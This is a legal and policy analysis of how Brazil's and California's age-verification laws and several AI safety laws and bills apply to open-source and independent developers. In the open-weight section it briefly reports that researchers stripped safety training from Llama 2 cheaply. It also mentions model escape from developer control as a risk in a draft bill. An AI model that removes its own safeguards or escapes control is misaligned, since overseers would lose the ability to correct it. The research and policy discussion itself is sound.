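Brazil's Law 15,211, known as the Digital ECA after the Portuguese initials of the country's Statute of the Child and Adolescent, is stricter and harder to interpret. The law firm TozziniFreire explains that the law covers any information-technology product or service aimed at minors or likely to reach them. The law names operating systems, and it does not let services rely on what users say about their age. Linuxiac's *Linux Distributions Begin Blocking Brazil Access Over New Digital Law* points out that it doesn't mention open-source software. A volunteer therefore had to guess whether minors were "likely" to use a system that mostly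 attracts programmers, and what age check would be good enough. The government issued the implementing rules, Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.880* (2026), on March 18, the day after the law took effect.

### Who blocked Brazil and who only considered it

On March 5, a user of the free operating system FreeBSD wrote to one of the project's mailing lists, proposing several ways to deal with the Brazilian law. The first was to block downloads from Brazil. In *Practical suggestions for resolving the Brazilian problem*, Vince (2026) called this an extreme solution that would alienate Brazilian users, but "the quickest to achieve given the lack of time". It was one person's suggestion, not a decision by FreeBSD.

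MidnightBSD, a small desktop system that Lucas Holt split off from FreeBSD in the mid-2000s, did exclude Brazilians. Linux Pro Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws* quotes the clause the project first added to its licence, which barred Californians from using the system on desktop computers from January 2027. The project then extended the clause to residents of any place that requires age verification for operating systems. It listed Brazil from March 17 and California from January 1, and said it would add Colorado, Illinois and New York if their bills passed. The clause also urged users to ask their representatives to repeal or replace the laws, so it was partly a protest.

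MidnightBSD said it excluded Brazil because of cost. *Sistemas deixam de operar com ECA Digital* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) quotes the project as saying that it would never be able to meet Brazil's requirements, because it was not a company and had no revenue to pay for verification services. But on the day the law took effect, Holt edited a page of the project's documentation, *Age Verification* (MidnightBSD, 2026), to say that Brazil required identity checks and that it was "unclear on how they apply to us". The project was therefore unsure whether the law covered it, and believed it could not afford to comply if it did.

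The same project reacted differently to California's law. Holt wrote a small background program that stores each user's age and reports an age range to other programs. The package manager, which installs software, can then refuse to install a program if the user is too young for it. A few volunteers could build this because California accepts whatever age the account holder enters. They could not do the same for Brazil. Ageless Linux, a project that publishes instructions for removing such tools, quotes a note attached to Holt's code: "This will not comply with Brazil or the proposed law in New York". Anyone with full control of an open-source system can also delete or alter the age check, so developers cannot easily promise a regulator that the check is reliable.

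MidnightBSD thus began complying with California's law, which was clear and cheap to follow, even while threatening in its licence to exclude Californians. It blocked users in Brazil, where the law was unclear and compliance was expensive. Because the two laws differed in both respects, comparing them can't show whether doubt or cost mattered more. An authoritative ruling that Brazil's law covered MidnightBSD would not have ended the block, because the project still could not have paid for identity checks. Only a ruling that it was exempt would have removed its stated reasons for the block.

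Arch Linux 32 began blocking Brazil on the same day. It maintains a version of Arch Linux for old 32-bit processors, such as the Pentium 4, which the main project stopped supporting in 2017. In a notice, the project told Brazilians that it could not provide services in their jurisdiction because it lacked the resources for "auditable" age checks and identity verification. That explanation assumes that the law applied. Brazilians with old computers lost one of the few modern systems available to them. Correio Braziliense also reported that enforcement would begin only after a six-month adjustment period, so both projects acted well before a fine was likely.

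Other reported blocks were less certain. Linuxiac, relying partly on Reddit posts, named Bazzite, a Linux system for gaming, among the projects restricting access. In a comment on the article, a reader linked to a post and said that in it Bazzite blamed a misconfigured download network. Anyone counting blocks from news reports might therefore have mistaken a technical fault for a chilling effect.

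Manjaro, another Linux distribution, told users in its *Notice* that its use in Brazil would "most likely change". According to Linuxiac, Manjaro's developers were considering a warning in the installer or limits on accounts for minors but had no clear plan. A moderator on the main Arch Linux forum wrote that the project had no position on the new laws.

BigLinux, a Brazilian distribution, wrote software to comply instead of blocking users. BigLinux's *Notice* describes supervised accounts that let parents restrict apps, websites and screen time, with all the settings kept on the device. In BigLinux's *Comunicado à Comunidade*, one of its volunteer developers complained of misinformation, panic and "theatrical" blocks. BigLinux had a stronger reason to try to comply, because a distribution written for Brazilians can't block Brazil and keep its users. Its example shows that volunteers could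 offer parental controls, but not that the regulator would accept them as proof of age.

### What Brazilian officials said afterwards

The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces the Digital ECA. The law firm BMA reports that in the first phase of its monitoring, the agency gave priority to app stores and "proprietary" operating systems, whose owners restrict copying and modification. This made the agency less likely to pursue volunteers, but it did not settle whether the law covered them.

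On April 30 the agency opened a consultation on draft guidance about who must comply, and planned to close it on June 15. According to ANPD's *Eca Digital (English)*, a second version of the guide was open to public comment until early July. Trench Rossi's *Public Consultation (Tomada de Subsídios) by ANPD regarding the Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance is advisory and aims to make the law more predictable. GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers* says the draft indicated that free software and systems built collaboratively should not have the same obligations as proprietary services. This was encouraging, but volunteers who could not meet the full obligations would still have needed to know what the lighter ones were.

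The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business, researchers and civil society, agreed that the law was unclear. In its *Nota pública sobre o impacto do ECA Digital em sistemas operacionais*, approved on June 18, the committee called the doubts of smaller and lower-risk providers reasonable. It asked the ANPD to distinguish more explicitly between free and proprietary systems, and to take care in applying Article 12 to open-source ones. It said that an operating system basically lets people control a machine, whereas a digital platform combines many services and handles user data differently. The Open Source Initiative's *Engaging on Age Attestation Policy in Brazil* describes a submission that also asked the ANPD to take account of community-led development.

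By October 28 the ANPD had published a guide to who must comply. *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) lists operating systems, social networks, games and online shops among the services the guide addresses.

The blocks seem to have remained in place after these statements. MidnightBSD 4.0.4, released in April, had age checks in its installer, but the project was still excluding Brazil and certain US states until it had tools that complied with their laws, according to The Distro Write Project's *MidnightBSD 4.0.4* (2026). Neither MidnightBSD nor Arch Linux 32 appears to have announced since then that Brazilians may use its system again.

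This sequence is the closest thing so far to a test of whether clarification reverses a chilling effect, because the ANPD was explaining the law without changing it. But it is a weak test, because for most of the year the agency offered only enforcement priorities and a draft, and volunteers outside Brazil may not follow announcements in Portuguese. Once a project has set up a block, leaving it in place also takes almost no effort. Both projects had said that they could not pay for compliance, so a promise of lighter duties may not have been enough for them. On the scale of evidential strength, the blocks are observed changes. MidnightBSD's note of March 17 comes close to tying one of them to unclear wording, though cost is an equally good explanation.

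### How Colorado and California changed their texts

Open-source developers took part in a committee hearing on the Colorado bill on April 23. GitHub reports that committee members said they did not intend to cover open-source operating systems or the services developers use to share code. An amendment clarified that the bill did not cover software that people install from outside an app store, including from public code repositories. That wording helps people who post programs online more than it helps operating system developers, who would have to rely on the committee members' stated intent unless the text also excluded the operating system itself.

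California Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced a bill to amend it, AB 1856, on February 11, 2026. The news site CyberInsider says the bill followed concerns from Linux developers and EFF. The Assembly committee's April analysis instead traces it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who asked legislators when he signed AB 1043 to address complaints from streaming services and video game companies, whose customers often share an account with family. The analysis lists a film-industry group and two technology trade groups as opponents of AB 1856, but no open-source organization.

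Legislators added the open-source exemption in May, after what EFF called "public outrage". EFF still opposed the bill because other amendments would have made browsers and websites collect ages too. Legislators later removed that requirement, and EFF dropped its opposition in July. Both chambers passed the final version in late August with no votes against it. Newsom signed it on September 10, and it became Chapter 184 of the state's 2026 statutes, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026).

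The final text keeps the old definition of an operating system provider but excludes any person or entity that distributes "an operating system or application" on licence terms that let a recipient "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". It also limits the age question to systems with an account setup feature.

MidnightBSD's ban on Californians was due to start on the same day as the law, so the project can now drop it before it takes effect. If it does, that will not show the effect of clearer wording alone, because AB 1856 removed a duty that had probably applied to the project. Keeping the ban might put the project's exemption at risk. The exemption depends on what the licence permits, and a court could doubt that a licence lets Californians copy and modify a system it forbids them to use. MidnightBSD could answer that its clause restricts only use, but deleting the clause would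 be safer.

### What the exemption leaves out

AB 1856 exempts open-source distributors only from the duties of an operating system provider. The law also regulates app stores and app developers, and neither definition has an exception for open-source licences.

A "covered application store" is a public website or service that distributes applications from third-party developers and helps people download them. Most Linux distributions run an online archive of programs that other people wrote, which seems to fit this definition. The law excludes stores that offer only plug-ins for another program, and does not count software components as applications unless a store offers them to consumers as stand-alone programs. These exclusions exempt a library of code, but not an archive that also contains games and web browsers. GitHub had warned that such broad definitions could cover package managers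 and sites for sharing code.

A covered store must ask the user's operating system provider for an age signal. If a distribution is exempt as a provider, its archive would have to request a signal that nobody is required to send. A court might decide that the store duty does not apply then, or that the archive only has to ask.

The law may matter more to app developers than to operating system developers. A student who offers a free note-taking app through Google's store is a "developer" under the final text, even if the app is open source. She must request an age signal when someone downloads and launches the app, and the law then treats her as knowing the user's age group when other laws on children's data apply. She is not liable for an incorrect signal if she makes a good-faith effort to comply. Her duty is reasonably clear, so if she withdraws the app because of it, she is probably reacting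 to the work involved.

### SteamOS, Windows and Android

The exemption applies to a kind of distributor rather than to particular software. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) argues that Microsoft and Google could therefore try to use it. Microsoft sells Windows under a restrictive licence, but it also gives away PowerShell, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands, under a licence that allows copying and modification. Read literally, the exemption covers Microsoft because the company distributes "an application" on those terms. Microsoft would then have no duty to add age signals to Windows, because an exempt entity does not count as an operating system provider.

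A court would have good reason to reject this argument. Google and Apple also publish some open-source software, so the literal reading could exempt nearly every company that the law was meant to regulate. The exception's final words, "the software", also suggest that the open licence has to cover the same system to which the disputed duties would apply.

But Microsoft would have a textual argument too. Someone who distributes only an application is not an operating system provider, so they need no exemption from that role. If the exception applied only to operating systems with an open licence, the words "or application" would have no effect, and courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect. Novaknown reported in September that neither a court nor the Attorney General had settled the question. The Attorney General's view will carry particular weight because only the Attorney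 General can sue under the law.

SteamOS is hard to classify even if the exemption depends on the product. Valve, a games company, builds it from Linux and other open-source programs and installs it on its Steam Deck handheld console. It also includes Steam, Valve's program for buying and launching games, and users may not modify or redistribute Steam. The statute has no explicit rule for a system that combines open-source and proprietary licences. Android raises a similar problem, since Google publishes its core as open source, but most Android phones sold in California add closed software from Google and the manufacturer.

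| Distributor and system | If the exemption follows the entity | If the exemption follows the product |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, entirely open-source distribution | Exempt | Exempt |
| Volunteers, distribution with some closed drivers | Exempt | Unclear |
| Valve, SteamOS | Exempt, because Valve also publishes open-source programs | Unclear |
| Google, Android as sold on phones | Exempt | Unclear, but probably covered |
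| Microsoft, Windows | Exempt | Covered |

The broader reading of the exemption is safer for volunteers because many distributions include closed software that makes Wi-Fi or graphics chips work, and its licence may allow copying but not modification. If a court narrowed the exemption to keep Windows covered, those volunteers could again be unsure whether they are exempt. The legislature could avoid this by exempting a person only "with respect to" a particular operating system, and by stating whether a few closed components disqualify that system.

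## Which AI laws could reach an independent developer?

California's age-check law covered volunteers because it defined an operating system provider without regard to size or income. Most laws on the safety of advanced AI instead apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing. Suppose a developer downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on a few thousand letters so that it rewrites official correspondence in plain language. She uploads the result to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, under an open-source licence and with a donation link.

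| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover her? | What could bring her in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but most high-risk duties start later | Mostly not | Running the model as a public service, or offering it for a use such as hiring |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No | Using more than 10²⁶ operations of her own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Almost certainly not | Training on a similar scale |
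| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Probably not | Offering the model for decisions about jobs, housing or loans |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Almost certainly not | Training on a similar scale, or working with a company under an emergency order |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A provider is anyone, including an individual, who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and supplies it under their own name, for payment or free. The Act treats models and systems differently. The weights our developer uploads are a model, and they become part of a system once somebody adds an interface that people can use.

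Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

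At first it was unclear whether fine-tuning a general-purpose model made someone a provider under the EU AI Act. The Act's preamble limits a fine-tuner's duties to the modification, which implies that she has some, so a careful reader had reason to think that the Act might cover everyone who fine-tuned such a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if her fine-tuning takes more than a third as much computing as training the original model did, which a hobbyist's almost never does. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so it is unlikely to pursue someone who relies on them.

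Donations raise much the same question under the AI Act as under the Cyber Resilience Act, because both laws define supply to the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The AI Act's preamble excludes components that their makers sell or otherwise monetise from the open-source exemptions. It gives paid technical support as an example of monetisation but does not mention donations. The Commission's 2026 guidance on donation links concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, so our developer could rely on it only by analogy.

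If she also sets up a web page where people can paste in a letter and get a simpler version, her position changes because she is then running an AI system. The Act exempts open-source systems, but not from its bans, its high-risk rules or its transparency duties. Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that generate text have had to mark the output as artificial in a form that computers can detect, with extra time for systems already on the market. Systems that only help with "standard editing", or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, are exempt from marking. Turning a tax notice into plain language might count as editing or as writing something new. She also can't be sure that being unpaid protects her, because the Act covers putting a system "into service" as well as selling it, and its definition of putting into service doesn't require commercial activity.

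Small businesses face a much smaller maximum fine than under the GDPR. For them, the maximum for breaching the transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If our developer counts as a small business and takes in €2,000 a year, the most she could be fined is €60.

The high-risk rules would matter more. They cover systems intended for uses such as ranking job applicants, and a developer who offered her model for that purpose would need risk management, documentation and human oversight, whatever the model's licence. If she offers it only for rewriting letters and an employer adapts it to rank applicants, the Act generally makes the employer the provider of the high-risk system.

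The EU settled the AI part of its digital simplification package in 2026 but is still negotiating the GDPR part. The AI changes postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This gives our developer more time to learn about the high-risk rules. The changes also banned systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, which could affect hobbyists who fine-tune image models. They did not rewrite the definition of a provider or the main open-source exemptions, so it is no clearer how the law applies to her web page.

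### California, New York and Colorado

SB 53, the first American state law on the most powerful AI models, applies to "frontier developers". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. If our developer fine-tuned an open-weight model above that line, her version might be a frontier model too. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing to train the model. The law does not apply to her because her own training uses only a tiny fraction of that amount.

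A reader can miss those words because summaries leave them out. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of models that needed a great deal of computing. A hobbyist who had just trained a version of such a model could think the description included her.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models, and its basic duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. Anyone who crossed the law's computing threshold would have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

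New York's RAISE Act began with wider definitions. The first version published by the New York State Senate counted any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, even if it cost almost nothing. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Hobbyists do it often, so that definition, read alone, could reasonably have alarmed them. But the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 placed the duties on large developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a hobbyist could have made a frontier model without acquiring any duties.

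When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on March 27, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amended law drops the distillation clause and adopts California's definition of a frontier model nearly word for word. The amended law also removes a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard whose application would have been hard to predict.

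Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to assess whether the New York law covers them, which is sensible for a company planning a very large training run. Our developer could make that assessment in a minute, but she may not know that, and she has no lawyer to tell her. The law covers unaccredited researchers only if they train on the same scale as the leading companies. An amateur could infer that it covers all of them, because the amended act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research.

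Colorado instead based its law on what an AI system is used for. Its 2024 AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It defined a developer as someone doing business in Colorado who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. Fine-tuning could qualify as a substantial modification, and it was debatable whether accepting a donation from someone in Denver counted as doing business in Colorado. After delaying the act, the legislature replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on notices, documentation and explanations for people affected by automated decisions.

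The new law concerns technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A tool for simplifying letters should fall outside it. If our developer advertised the same model for screening tenants, she might have to give landlords documentation about its uses and limits. She controls what she advertises, so the law's reach is fairly predictable for her, although courts and regulators will have to interpret "materially influences."

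### How SB 1047 changed in 2024

California's SB 1047, a bill that never took effect, was the subject of a fierce dispute about AI law and open-source developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to prevent mass-casualty attacks and other disasters involving very powerful models. An early version, copied in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual safety certifications.

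The first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Training methods improve quickly, so the second test could in time have covered models that used far fewer operations and cost far less to make. The law might then have reached a small company, or eventually an individual.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether she could rule out hazardous capabilities. If she could not, she had to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against them and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Hazardous capabilities included those that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. A company that released a model's weights would therefore have had to consider anything strangers might later train it to do.

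The bill called modified copies "derivative models". It imposed the main duties before training on the developer of the original model, so it did not require every hobbyist to certify a fine-tuned version. But it set no limit on how far someone could alter a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for it. The definition of a full shutdown also covered copies and derivatives held by "a person", without specifying whom. A company cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so on a literal reading it could not release weights and still be able to carry out the full shutdown the bill required.

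Open-source developers objected to all of this. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued that the state should regulate how people use AI systems rather than the release of models, since a model by itself is only a file of numbers. Many critics predicted that companies such as Meta would stop publishing weights, which would deprive universities and small developers of the models they build on. Others warned that programmers could go to prison for an error, because developers had to make certifications under penalty of perjury.

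Wiener replied that the bill was aimed at a few very large companies and, correctly, that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not a mistaken prediction. He also accepted that some of the wording was too broad and amended it. By the summer of 2024, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Amendments also limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

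The version in the committee's analysis still had no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division would have set the threshold for fine-tuning. A future official could in theory have set it low enough to affect small companies. In August legislators closed this gap by requiring the fine-tuning itself to cost more than $10 million. They also removed the division and the perjury provision, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar standard from negligence law.

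| Fear | Support in the February text | Support in the final August text |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists would have to certify models they fine-tuned | Weak, because the main duties fell on the original developer | None below $10 million of fine-tuning |
| The law would come to cover cheap models | Strong, because of the test of similar performance | None below $100 million of training |
| Developers would have to shut down copies held by strangers | Strong on a literal reading | None |
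| An honest mistake could lead to a perjury conviction | Weak, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood | None |
| Companies would stop releasing the weights of the largest models | Strong | Moderate, because their duty of care extended to modified copies |

Some critics did not keep up with the amendments. In an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill's "kill switch" would make developers afraid to build on open models, since the programs they depended on might be shut down. That was a fair concern about the February version, but Wiener had already addressed most of it. Although Li is one of the best-informed people in the field, her view of the bill's reach was about two months out of date.

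The last fear in the table still applied under the final bill because it did not depend on unclear definitions. A company that trained a covered model had to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm from modified copies as well as the original. Our developer would have had no duties, but she might have lost access to the largest open-weight models. That loss would have come partly from doubt about what a court would consider "reasonable" and partly from a burden the legislature intended.

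Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The amendments that reassured small developers had strengthened that focus. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis calls that law "much narrower than its predecessor". It has no shutdown requirement and relies on disclosure instead of a general duty of care.

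### The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had not reached the House floor by September 17, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had.

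The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Even larger companies would have to hire government-licensed organizations to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

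Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" because coverage depends on large investments in AI. This is true of the upper tiers. The lowest tier has no spending test, but the cost of using 10²⁶ operations has a similar effect.

The federal bill defines a frontier developer a little less clearly than California does. Its definition covers an "entity" that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications in "subsection (l)", but the bill numbers its definitions, so there is no subsection (l). The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft, since *l* is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. A hobbyist might instead mistake the letter for the number 1 and turn to paragraph (1), which concerns something else.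 The bill also does not specify whether an individual is an entity. The definition still most naturally covers only a developer who uses the computing power herself, but California's wording makes this explicit, and the federal bill could easily copy it.

The bill's emergency powers come closer to reaching our developer. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of its development or release. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to versions anyone had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model. An order to the company behind our developer's base model would therefore cover her letter-writing version by default. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

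Under a separate paragraph, an order binds only the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use similar words for injunctions and have long held that such injunctions do not bind outsiders who act independently. If our developer has no dealings with the company, she could probably leave her model online even after reading about the order. She would be less sure if the company had given her free computing time or promoted her work.

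This is the clearest place in the bill where people could think the law reaches further than it does. Someone who reads that an order applies to fine-tuned models, and then reads the penalties, may delete a harmless model without finding the paragraph that protects her. A hosting site, considering its own liability, might also remove every version of the model, much as GitHub removed youtube-dl. Our developer would then lose her page even if the order did not bind her.

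The bill would also override certain state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic AI risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. But the clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new. This dispute would matter little to our developer because the California and New York laws do not cover her. Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

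Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a rival proposal in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's account, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assessed.

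People who wanted stronger rules immediately criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law.

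The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If an override is vague, a developer may understand exactly what Colorado's law requires and still not know whether the law is valid, and better drafting of the state law cannot remove that doubt. Large companies can prepare for both outcomes while the courts decide, but a volunteer would have to either do work that might prove unnecessary or risk ignoring a law that remained valid.

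### The case for covering open-weight releases

The strongest reason not to exempt every open-weight model from these laws is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault, refuse a dangerous customer or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do none of these things, so any check has to come before release.

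Safety training does not solve the problem, because users can remove it. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities (*BadLlama*, 2023). A developer who assessed only the model's behaviour at release would miss what it could do after users modified it. The first version of SB 1047 therefore counted capabilities that outsiders might bring out, a provision that alarmed open-source developers.

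Opponents answer that a law should consider how much a release adds to existing dangers. Someone planning an attack may find the same information in a textbook or use a model published abroad. Open weights also let independent researchers examine models without a company's permission, which can be hard to get, as the disputes over section 1201 show. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

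Models have become much more capable since then, which strengthens the case for checking the most powerful ones before release. But a law requiring those checks need not cover everyone who modifies these models. The company that first publishes the weights makes the decision that can't be undone, and it has the money and staff to test them. When our developer uploads her version, anyone who wants to misuse the original can already get it, and training the model to simplify letters adds no danger.

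Some fine-tuning does add danger, though. A person could train an open model on specialist data about pathogens at little cost, and a law based only on the amount of computing would not cover this. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Independent developers can be confident that the current law does not cover them, but less sure about a later one. If legislators extend the law, covering particular dangerous capabilities or training data would affect far fewer people than covering all fine-tuning.

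The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders bind only a company and those who act with it, so most hobbyists could ignore them. For the same reason, an order issued after a model's weights are public would leave thousands of copies in circulation. Extending the order to everyone with a copy would do more to contain a dangerous model, but it would also criminalize people who had wilfully kept a harmless version.

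### Evidence that AI laws have changed what people release

There is very little evidence that AI laws have changed what independent developers release, and most of it is of the weakest grade. The predictions about SB 1047 are stated fears about a bill that never became law, and they came largely from people trying to defeat or amend it. The bill's text supported some of these fears, so developers had reason to worry, but this doesn't show that any of them dropped a project.

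The observed changes come from companies. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, withheld rights to those models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there, so a hobbyist in Lisbon could not lawfully fine-tune them, although one in Ohio could. Independent developers lost access to useful models, but Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using personal data for training under the GDPR. Meta also had an incentive to put pressure on the EU, and it could afford good legal advice.

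Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has likewise excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its open-weight Hunyuan models. The licences are public, so the exclusion counts as an observed change. Tencent gives no reason for it in the licences. The reason could be AI law, privacy law, copyright or a general wish to avoid foreign courts.

Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models they have fine-tuned, blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025, citing the cost and legal risk of the Online Safety Act. The act regulates online platforms and is not an AI law. A law on hosting may therefore affect people who fine-tune models more than a law written for AI companies does.

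No well-documented case has emerged of an independent developer withdrawing or withholding a model because of SB 53, the RAISE Act or Colorado's law. This is unsurprising, since two of the three have not taken effect and the other applies only to training on an enormous scale. Hugging Face passed one million models in September 2024, a month after the EU AI Act entered into force, and had roughly two million a year later. This growth makes a large general retreat unlikely, but Europeans or people working on sensitive subjects could still have pulled back.

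The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a better test because, like its later guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, they clarified the law without changing it. Hugging Face's public records show when users uploaded each model and often which model they started from, but many users do not state where they live. A researcher who could identify enough European users could compare their uploads with those of other users, before and after the guidelines came out. This might produce the first evidence about AI law to reach the fourth grade.

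## Do numerical thresholds make an AI law's reach predictable?

A compute threshold in a law is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Even a large version of the project to fine-tune an open-weight model to simplify official letters would need hundreds of times more compute to reach the lowest threshold and millions of times more to reach the highest. Its developer can therefore badly misjudge her compute and still correctly conclude that she is below every threshold. But the highest threshold now misses some very capable models, because companies have learned to train them with less compute.

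### Estimating the number of operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore roughly

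C ≈ 6 · P · D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the larger number into the formula overestimates the amount of computation fifteenfold.

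Developers can also estimate the total number of operations from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a model that used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour. The table converts the main legal thresholds into dollars, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

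| Operations | Where the line applies | What it means for a model above it | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | $110,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | $11 million |
| 10²⁶ | California, and New York from January 2027 | A frontier model, if it is general-purpose | $110 million |

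California adds a revenue test of $500 million a year for its heavier duties, and the FRONTIER Act would add tests of both revenue and AI spending.

The lowest EU threshold is the only one that a small research group could plausibly cross, and it is also the least firm. The Commission calls it an "indicative criterion". A model above it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below it may exceptionally count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were ones that academics and non-profits had trained only for research.

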